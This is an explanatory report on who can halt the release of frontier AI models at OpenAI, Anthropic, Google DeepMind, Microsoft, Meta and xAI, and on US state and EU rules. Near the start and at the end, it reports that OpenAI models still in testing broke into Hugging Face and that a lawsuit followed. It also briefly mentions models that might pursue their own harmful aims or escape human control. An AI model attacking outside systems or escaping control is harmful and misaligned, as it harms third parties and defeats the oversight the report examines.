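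The gap on internal use is more serious. The newer framework mostly covers models that OpenAI has released, but an AI company can use a model for months before releasing it. The OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested. The Preparedness Framework, by contrast, covers agents used only by OpenAI's staff if those agents substantially advance what AI can do. It also requires that, before OpenAI uses a model with High cyber abilities internally on a large scale, there are safeguards against the model acting on harmful aims of its own. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, welcomed this attention to internal use but found the proposed safeguards inadequate.

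Under the new framework, the directors of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides the company's most advanced models in the EU, also oversee severe risks for EU purposes. They and the SSC receive material changes to the framework "for oversight", but the framework does not explicitly give either of them the power to reject a change.

### How the SSC gained the power to halt a release

The board created the SSC on 28 May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024), so at first the committee could not stop a release by itself. Its original members were four directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, and five of the company's technical and policy experts. Altman therefore helped to review the work of his own management team.

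In September 2024 OpenAI made the SSC what it called an independent committee of the board. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman. Altman and the employees were no longer members.

OpenAI also announced, in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), that the SSC would oversee launches "along with the full board", with the authority to delay a release. This wording left it unclear whether the SSC could delay a release alone. The April 2025 framework did not settle this, because it lets the SSC review decisions but lets only the board reverse them. OpenAI also promised in the 2024 announcement that the SSC would approve its safety framework, but Appendix B does not mention this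 approval.

OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that has a public mission as well as shareholders. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because they supervise charities in their states. After they pressed OpenAI to change the plan, the nonprofit kept control, and in October 2025 both agreed not to object.

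The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI also signed, contains five provisions that bear directly on releases:

- The SSC is a committee of the Foundation, not of the company.
- It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model meets OpenAI's own standards for release.
- The company and the Foundation will sign a contract that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
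- The SSC's chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend all meetings of its board and committees and receives the same information as its directors.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.

The second provision gives the SSC a broader power than most bank risk committees have over individual transactions. A bank's trading desk can usually trade within its limits without further approval, but the SSC can stop the release of a model that has passed every test in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has not updated the framework since the agreement, so it still describes only the board's power to reverse a decision.

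The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) correctly reported that the SSC can halt releases, but its wording, "will even have the power to stop the release of a new product", makes the power sound new. Under the California text, the SSC "has and will continue to have" it. The newspaper was summarising the Delaware Department of Justice's announcement, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), which lists the power to halt releases but omits the approval right. The approval right may be the stronger of the two.

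An approval right would make each release wait for the SSC, while a power to halt would not. California's text includes both powers, but it describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice", meaning the practice before the restructuring, which outsiders do not know in detail. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that defined the SSC's authority. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays, but this does not settle whether every release needs its consent.

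### Who could overrule the SSC?

Under the California agreement, management cannot overrule the SSC. The Foundation's board might be able to, since the SSC is one of its committees and the agreement does not explicitly rule this out. Apart from the restrictions on the chair, the agreement does not specify who may sit on the committee, so the board could replace members who objected to a release.

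The board could also reduce the SSC's authority. It would have to notify California's attorney general before any material change, but it would not need the attorney general's consent. The contract on the approval right has weaker protection, because OpenAI only has to send the attorney general material amendments "promptly", which could mean after they take effect.

Still, these commitments are harder to abandon than a company policy. Disputes over the agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end it without the attorney general's written consent. By contrast, the chief executive can change the Preparedness Framework through the company's ordinary decision process, although the board can reverse the change.

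The SSC's backing also depends on the Foundation's control of the company. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them as long as it holds a special class of shares. The Foundation's board decides whether to give up those shares. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control.

### Two boards with mostly the same directors

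The Foundation's board is supposed to supervise the company, but nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year. One of the nine is Altman, the chief executive, so he is a member of the board that can reverse his decisions.

The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later advised the US government. Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, but the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would be a non-voting observer on it.

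The agreements required a second Foundation-only director within a year. California's text calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides Kolter. "Current" could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025, which Christiano was not. But Delaware's announcement does not include that word, and even *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of OpenAI, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, about six weeks before the deadline.

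If all 11 Foundation directors vote, six make a majority, so Kolter and Christiano would need at least four more votes. Those votes would have to come from people who also sit on the company's board, because every other Foundation director does. The SSC's other members must sit on both boards for the same reason. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are still on the SSC, Kolter and Christiano hold two of its five votes and would need one more to halt a release by majority.

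An advantage of shared directors is that they hear about the company's plans first-hand and can act for the Foundation without waiting for another board to brief them. They must also put the mission first on both boards when dealing with safety and security issues. The agreement requires them to take annual training on these duties.

But these directors would be reviewing decisions they had helped make or supervise at the company. Some may also have business reasons to avoid a dispute with its management. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent. These arrangements make the SSC less separate from the company than its place in the Foundation suggests, though they don't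 show that any director has put business before safety.

### What counts as a safety decision?

The SSC's approval right covers company actions "relating to safety and security". Similar wording determines when the company's directors must ignore shareholders' interests, a duty meant to offset the overlap between the boards. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

The California Attorney General's text connects the approval right to the company's safety and security processes and practices for "model development and deployment". The release of a new model with High cyber abilities clearly fits that description. A military contract for an existing model is harder to classify, and so is a price cut that brings a risky model to ten times as many users. Management could reasonably call either a business decision, and the SSC could just as reasonably call it a safety decision.

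The public documents do not establish who would settle a disagreement over whether a decision falls within the scope of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). If management does, the SSC could lose its say over a risky decision without anyone overruling it, as Axon's ethics board did over the company's drone plans. The SSC would be better protected if it could decide what falls within its scope, as the Safety Advisory Group does for unclear cases under the Preparedness Framework.

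In November 2025 Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had criticized the restructuring, called the result a "substantial improvement" on the original proposal, largely because of the duty to put the mission first in safety decisions (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). By September 2026 the coalition was asking OpenAI to publish the relevant part of the contract and to disclose whether the SSC had reviewed its agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep some terms confidential, but publishing the definition of "safety and security" would probably reveal little to competitors or attackers.

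It is also unclear whether the SSC can halt internal use of a model. In the California agreement, the power to halt refers to the "release" of models, and a model used only by OpenAI's researchers has not been released in the ordinary sense. The SSC could argue that its power to require safeguards covers such a model, or that its approval right does, because that right covers development. Whether either argument would succeed depends on the unpublished contract.

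## Who can stop a release at other AI companies?

At Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, executives or a review group inside management normally decide whether to release a model. xAI's published framework does not name a decision-maker. None of the five appears to have an equivalent of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of directors with a general power to halt releases. Anthropic comes closest, because its directors and an outside trust must both approve if the company justifies a risk largely by pointing to its competitors.

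The directors of any company can order the chief executive to stop a launch, or appoint a chief executive who will. But they have to hear about the problem first, so their role in each framework matters.

| Company and date of framework | Who reviews the risks | Who decides | Directors' part in an ordinary release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal experts, sometimes with outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | They hear of the decision afterwards |
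| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Safety staff and a launch forum | The launch forum | None specified |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who test the model | Senior executives or their delegates | None specified |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with specialist reviewers | An unnamed "leadership team" | None specified |
| xAI, August 2025 | "Risk owners" for each type of risk | Not specified | None specified |

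Microsoft, Meta and xAI may have changed their procedures since 2025.

### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from the company's models. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the models it has released and on some that only its own staff use. Each report estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it.

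Internal experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. It then goes to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether its assessment is good enough and whether "any downstream deployment or development plans" can go ahead. They then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors.

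The Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal authority than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only advises. The officer's duties include approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, so a launch seems to need the consent of both the officer and the chief executive. But the policy does not specify what happens if the two disagree, or who appoints, pays or can remove the officer. If the chief executive can replace the officer, the approval right is much weaker in a serious dispute. A large US bank's chief risk officer is usually better protected.

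The officer also monitors whether the policy gets enough resources and reviews major contracts for consistency with it. Staff who suspect a breach can report it to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the report is about the officer, one of the recipients must be a director. The board receives a summary of all these reports every quarter.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, so many models come out between them. When it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. If it concludes that a model used only by its staff could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it must publish such an analysis within 30 days. The policy sets out the approval steps for Risk Reports but does not repeat them for these separate analyses.

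Anthropic has also changed the standard that the two decision-makers apply. Earlier versions of the policy committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. A February 2026 rewrite separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe.

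That may be true, but it leaves the officer with fewer fixed rules to cite when refusing a launch. An officer who could once point to a missing safeguard that the rules required now often has to argue that the risks outweigh the benefits, a judgement a chief executive can more easily dispute. Anthropic has made one firmer commitment. If it is about to develop a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, unless it comes to believe that it has lost its lead.

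### When Anthropic's directors and trustees must approve

The board and the Trust gain the right to approve a decision to go ahead when "marginal risk" plays a major role in it. Marginal risk is the danger that one company's models add beyond what other companies' models already create.

In an invented example, Anthropic's experts estimate that a new model would create a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe if it were the only one in the world. Rival models already offer criminals much the same help, and together they create a 2% chance. Adding Anthropic's model raises the total to 2.1%. An executive could call the launch unacceptable because of the 1% figure, or nearly harmless because it adds only 0.1 percentage points. If the case for launching relies heavily on the second argument, the chief executive and the officer cannot approve the Risk Report by themselves.

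Every company in a race can argue that its own contribution is small, and all of them can be right while the total keeps growing. It is therefore sensible to require a second opinion when a company makes this argument. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes the requirement as an additional commitment for special cases.

The trigger is weak because the policy does not define a "major role" and leaves judgement calls about interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer could therefore decide that competitors played only a minor part in the reasoning, and the board and the Trust would hear about the decision afterwards. They could then object, since they receive the full report and the internal criticism.

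The Trust also has some control over outside scrutiny. In April 2026, it gained the right to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026, list of policy changes). Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings. The company must arrange a review if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each determine that important information has been left out.

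These reviews inform people but do not delay a launch. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. It hopes to have the reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, but does not yet require this.

At least 200 employees also receive the complete report. Until July 2026, the policy entitled all staff with ordinary security clearance to it; they now get a version with minimal deletions. Employees cannot block a decision, but a chief executive who has to defend the reasoning behind it to hundreds of informed colleagues may decide more carefully.

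The board must approve changes to the policy itself, in consultation with the Trust. At OpenAI, management makes the final decision on changes to the equivalent framework.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors

Anthropic created the Trust to give some control of the company to people who don't profit from it. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and elect their own successors, normally for one-year terms. In July 2026, the company announced that the trustees had chosen Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, as a new member (Anthropic, 2026). Kahn (2026) reported the appointment of Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, in October.

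The Trust holds Class T shares, which let it elect and remove certain directors but carry no right to profits. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the original plan let the Trust elect one of five directors at first, with the number rising in stages to three. The board now has seven seats, and the Trust fills four.

The Trust did not have a working majority in early October 2026, however. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists three directors elected by the Trust: Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The Trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi.

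Under the company's charter, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. So if the Trust's three directors had wanted to stop a launch and the other three had not, Amodei would have decided the matter. If the empty seat had been filled, the vote could have been four to three for stopping the launch. A delay in appointing a director can therefore deprive an overseer of its majority even if the rules stay the same.

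The Trust's right to elect directors gives it power over who supervises the chief executive, but does not let it veto a launch. If Amodei and the officer approve a model and the trustees object two days later, the trustees can urge management to withdraw it, request an outside review, or press the directors they elected to intervene. These directors do not take orders from the Trust, but the trustees can replace them if they refuse. The new directors would then have to meet and win a vote before they could instruct Amodei, and by then customers might have been using the model for weeks.

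The power may still matter before a launch, because a chief executive who can lose the support of four directors has a reason to avoid decisions that would outrage the trustees. It probably works better against a pattern of reckless decisions than against a single one.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reports that the Trust can also block important decisions, on terms Anthropic had not disclosed. The approval right over marginal risk is one public example. According to loops, another part of the charter requires Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This gives the trustees time to act through the directors, which they don't have before an ordinary release.

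The trustees may also lack the expertise to judge AI safety. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Bernanke's experience of financial crises is relevant to running an institution under pressure, but it will not help him judge whether a test for biological weapons was too easy. The right to request outside reviews partly makes up for this.

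### Who can change the Trust?

From the start, a supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders, meaning some share of the votes well above half, could change the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a sceptical essay, collects the early public descriptions of this arrangement. The lawyers who described the design called this power "a kind of failsafe" that protects shareholders. The company, and groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough, could also enforce the trust agreement.

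The size of the supermajority determines who could change the Trust or block a change. If it were 60% of the votes, a few large investors might manage to change the Trust during a dispute, while at 90% a small group of loyal employees could prevent it. The early descriptions quoted in the essay gave no figure, and in October 2026 loops noted that the trust agreement was still not public. The charter allowed Class T shares to become ordinary shares only with the Trust's own consent, so loops concluded that the power to dismantle the Trust had to be in the agreement.

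Anthropic has since planned a new voting arrangement for its first public sale of shares. Under its *Form S-1* (2026), filed with US regulators on 26 October, the seven co-founders will jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the directors whom the Trust does not choose. The Trust will still choose most of the directors but will have no vote on general matters. Employees other than the founders will receive shares that carry votes only on "certain limited matters". *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts five classes of shares, one of which the public can buy. Anthropic began presenting the offer to investors on 10 November, according to its *Announcements*.

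As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, which would gain control of the company only once enough founders have left. On that reading, outside investors can no longer remove the Trust against the founders' wishes, which protects it from the people with the strongest interest in fast profits. But two of the founders are the chief executive and the president, whose work the Trust's directors supervise. Management could win a lasting conflict with the trustees if the other founders and the staff sided with it.

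The employees could therefore hold the deciding votes. Many of them joined because of Anthropic's stated concern for safety, and some will have read the full Risk Report. They also tend to own ordinary shares, which lose value if a launch fails or a competitor gets ahead.

### Google DeepMind's unnamed governance function

Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google, which belongs to Alphabet. The laboratory's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet and answers to Alphabet's board.

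In 2025 the laboratory publicly described two internal councils. Chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, the head of its responsibility work, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviewed research and projects against Google's AI principles. Co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council, which recommended safety measures and studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. Both councils were part of management and led by executives.

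The February 2025 version of the laboratory's safety framework named these two councils, and a third that covers compliance across Google, as examples of the bodies that would approve the company's response when a model approached a dangerous level of capability. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is less specific. A model that has reached such a level may go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The one-paragraph section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures", but does not name who conducts them or who is at the top of the escalation. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page still listed version 3.1 as the newest.

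The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes much of the update but calls the governance section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. Outsiders cannot check whether the right body approved a launch unless they know which body that is. Google could name its committees in a separate public list if it wants to be free to reorganise them without rewriting the framework.

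According to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026*, a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind "approves model releases", while other forums review products that use the models. This looks like an approval right that covers releases in general, not only dangerous ones. But the description does not name the forum's members or explain who could overrule them. It is also unclear whether the forum has taken over the work of the two older councils.

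An AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members complements these reviews. It gives some directors a more direct view of the subject than an executive summary would. Google does not describe the council as approving launches, and the directors on it serve alongside the managers they are supposed to supervise.

Google's framework is clearer about what triggers a review. Google tests a new frontier model before its first release to outside users, and retests later versions if they have become capable enough to put the earlier judgement in doubt. A small release to trusted testers can skip the full assessment if the governance function accepts the risk. The approval rule also covers "high-risk internal deployments" of models that might escape human control or greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI's agreement with California is much less clear about internal use.

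Like Anthropic, Google can take competitors into account. If a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little danger. Anthropic needs the consent of its directors and the Trust to rely heavily on that argument, while Google's framework treats it as one ordinary factor in the assessment and requires no extra approval.

### Microsoft's reviews and the joint board with OpenAI

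Microsoft reviews risky uses of AI separately from powerful models. Its Office of Responsible AI, set up in 2019, writes the company's internal rules and runs the reviews of risky uses. Under the Responsible AI Standard that Microsoft published in 2022, staff must tell the office about any "sensitive use", which is one that could affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights.

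For example, a sales team that wanted to sell a hospital a program that ranks patients for surgery would report the plan to the office. The office's specialists would examine it and set conditions, such as a human check on every ranking. Microsoft reported in 2024 that the office had received more than 900 submissions since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023. These figures show that people use the process, but not how many projects the office stopped or changed.

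The office is part of management. It sits below a Responsible AI Council of research, policy and engineering staff, which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, have led. A committee of Microsoft's directors oversees responsible AI along with environmental and social policy. The committee is similar in rank to a bank's risk committee, but its general duty to oversee policy does not give it the power to approve individual products.

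Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, covers the most powerful models, which might help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, or could act with advanced autonomy. Staff test a model and write a recommendation, which must show that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, then make the final decision. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce, but the same executives judge whether the reduction is sufficient.

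The Deployment Safety Board was more unusual because Microsoft and OpenAI shared it. Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI and put its models into products such as the Bing search engine, so a release by either company could embarrass or endanger both. They set up the board's procedures in 2021. In policy statements for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, they described a joint review of models above an agreed level of capability, including GPT-4. According to OpenAI's statement, the board had the right to approve releases by either company.

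The joint board is, in principle, a stronger check than a committee of one company's employees. Neither chief executive could give orders to the other company's representatives, and if the two sides disagreed, the model would not be approved or released. But both companies stood to earn money from the same launch, so they often had the same reason to approve it. The public statements did not explain how members voted or who settled disputes over whether a product needed review. Microsoft began one test of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval.

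It is unclear whether the board still exists. Microsoft and OpenAI's October 2025 announcement of a new agreement described their rights to each other's technology and an expert panel to verify any claim of reaching AGI, but did not mention the board. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives it no role either. The companies may have kept it without saying so publicly, but it can't be counted as a current safeguard without evidence that it still meets.

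### Meta's leadership team and its automated reviews

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 sorts models by how much they would help someone cause a catastrophe with a cyberattack or a chemical or biological weapon. Under the framework, Meta must stop developing a model that would uniquely enable such an attack. It may keep developing a model that would help substantially without being decisive, but must not release it until safeguards have reduced the risk to a moderate level.

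At Meta, research and product teams assess the remaining risk, with reviewers from other fields as needed. A "leadership team" then approves the release, asks for more tests or demands stronger safeguards. Meta's framework does not identify these leaders, give anyone outside the team a veto or set out an appeal. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chairman, and his shares carry a majority of the votes, so he can replace directors who disagree with him. Anthropic's founders will also hold a majority of the general vote, but the Trust elects directors they cannot outvote at a shareholders' meeting.

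Most of Meta's launches are changes to apps such as Instagram, which go through a separate product risk review. NPR reported in May 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. Previously, a product team generally could not launch an update until human reviewers had approved it. Under the new process, the team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The team itself then confirms that it has met them.

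Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex problems. But according to NPR, the documents showed the company was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Current and former employees worried that product teams, which Meta judges largely on how fast they launch, would assess their own risks.

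Automated review formally keeps the approval right, because a launch still needs a decision. It mainly changes who supplies the information and how much time anyone spends on it. If a team describes a feature for teenagers as a small layout change, a human reviewer might ask why it also alters who can message them. A system that relies on the questionnaire may miss this. But human reviewers also miss things when they have thousands of small updates to read, and automation could free them to focus on the few dangerous ones. The result depends on how well the system identifies those updates, which Meta's 90% figure doesn't measure.

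Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content, has no part in either process and cannot delay a model or a new feature. Meta has promised to follow the board's rulings on particular posts, but the board's broader policy recommendations are only advice.

### xAI's thresholds and risk owners

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes. Elon Musk founded xAI and runs SpaceX, so a dispute over a launch could rise through the whole company and still end with him.

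In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI planned to appoint "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The document did not specify whether a risk owner could block a release, who at the company would appoint the owners or what would happen if Musk overruled one. It described channels for employees to raise concerns, but no separate safety committee.

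The framework relied more on numbers. A model was fit for release only if it answered fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests in a set of tests. A fixed figure is easier to check than a committee's judgment of what is acceptable, and it can restrain an executive who is reluctant to challenge a published rule.

A release threshold has the same weakness as a bank's risk limit, because whoever controls the measurement can change the result. For example, a model that answers 60 of 1,000 dangerous requests, or 6%, might fail a test. If its developers then remove 20 of those 60 requests as too ambiguous, the same model has answered 40 of 980, or about 4%, and passes. A risk owner could prevent this only by controlling the test questions or having the authority to reject the new result.

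## Does any law require AI companies to give overseers a veto?

None of the main rules for developers of the most capable AI models, in three US states and the European Union, requires a company to give an internal overseer a veto. Most require a company to publish how it makes decisions but let it choose the method. The Common Rule is much stricter because it forbids a study without an IRB's approval. Even the US bank rule requires a risk committee and an officer who reports to it. AI companies do face penalties for breaking their own published policies, and directors have a general duty to monitor a company's central risks.

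### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies most of its duties to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills more than 50 people.

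The framework must cover ten topics, two of which directly concern internal oversight. The company must describe how it approaches "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe its "internal governance practices" for making sure staff carry out the framework. The law does not specify who the reviewers are, whom they report to or whether they can stop a release. A company could probably comply by describing a process in which the chief executive reads the test results and decides alone.

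This was a deliberate choice. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. An earlier draft required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law dropped them.

SB 53 requires large developers to let certain employees report dangers anonymously, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The company doesn't have to share a report with anyone accused in it. Directors therefore get some warnings that the chief executive did not select, though a quarterly schedule is slow for a launch decision. A warning in early April might not reach them until the end of June, after a release in May.

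SB 53's protection against retaliation covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, by Winshell (2025), criticises the late amendments that narrowed it. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of SB 53, but an engineer outside the safety team has less protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

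New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, so it too requires large developers to publish a framework and lets them choose their overseers. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act, according to Davis Polk, another law firm. The Act has no whistleblower provisions, so it has no equivalent to the quarterly reports to directors that California requires.

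Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) highlights its requirement that developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The audits begin in 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) adds that auditors must pass a conflict-of-interest check and that the law has detailed rules on publishing their reports. Illinois also requires quarterly summaries of whistleblower reports for officers and directors, much as California does.

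An audit could make an internal veto harder to ignore. If a company's framework requires a safety committee to approve each release, an auditor can check for the signed approvals. If executives only have to "consider" the committee's advice, the auditor can confirm that they were sent it, but not that it affected their decision. SB 315 doesn't require companies to give a committee the power to block a release.

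### The EU code's four responsibilities

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to prescribing an internal structure. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, asks companies that sign it to assign four responsibilities for severe risks:

- Ownership. The executives who run research and products manage the risks that their work creates.
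- Support and monitoring. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps with this work and checks it. This person "must not also be responsible for" research, products or other business that creates the risk.
- Oversight. A committee of directors, or a "suitable independent body (such as a council or board)", supervises the whole process.
- Assurance. Someone such as the head of internal audit tells that committee or body whether the process is adequate.

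Large banks divide responsibility similarly. Under the code, regulators will presume this arrangement is sufficient, but a company can choose another if it assigns the four responsibilities clearly. The measure sets no test for whether a council is independent, so a company might try to use a council of its own senior managers, though regulators could object.

Under the code, a company may proceed with a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". That wording does not specify who decides, and the company writes the criteria. The company must also explain to the EU's AI Office how it made the decision, normally by the time the model goes on sale. The AI Office can question the explanation, but the company can release the model without waiting for its approval.

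OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act is binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model or order its recall. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

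| Rule | Particular oversight body | Information that must reach directors | Overseer's power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None | Whistleblower reports every quarter | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | None | None | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | None | Whistleblower summaries every quarter | None |
| EU code, safety chapter | A committee of directors or an independent body, as one way to comply | Assurance that risk management is adequate, unless it goes to another independent body | None, though the company must not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable |

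### How a company's own promise can bind it

Under SB 53, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to recover. The law does not require companies to give overseers a veto, but a company can therefore make one legally protected by writing it into its framework.

Suppose the safety committees at two companies each object to a new model. The first company's framework requires the committee's approval for every release, while the second's gives the final decision to the chief executive, "taking the committee's views into account". If both chief executives release their models anyway, only the first company has broken the law, so a lawyer would probably advise other companies to use the second wording.

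The first company could also have changed its framework before the launch. SB 53 requires it to publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, but the change can take effect before publication. A company could remove its committee's veto on Monday, release the model on Tuesday, and publish the change and its justification three weeks later. This would embarrass the company, and it might lose money if customers or staff left, but the law doesn't clearly forbid it.

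The penalties are also small. New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original figures were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, about the smallest the rule covers, takes in $1 million roughly every 18 hours. Fines this small are unlikely to stop a valuable launch by themselves, so much of the deterrent effect comes from the publicity and investigation that precede them.

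Companies must make some promises, because a framework that omits a required topic violates the law. But they can separate those promises from practices they describe as voluntary. When OpenAI published its compliance framework, it said that the Preparedness Framework includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". This separation fits an incentive to limit liability, but it doesn't prove that was OpenAI's motive, since a short document for regulators has other uses. It also leaves some doubt about which promises California can enforce.

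In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and may therefore have violated SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, Fortune reported (Nolan, 2026).

In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. Its caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. The OpenAI Foundation is also a defendant.

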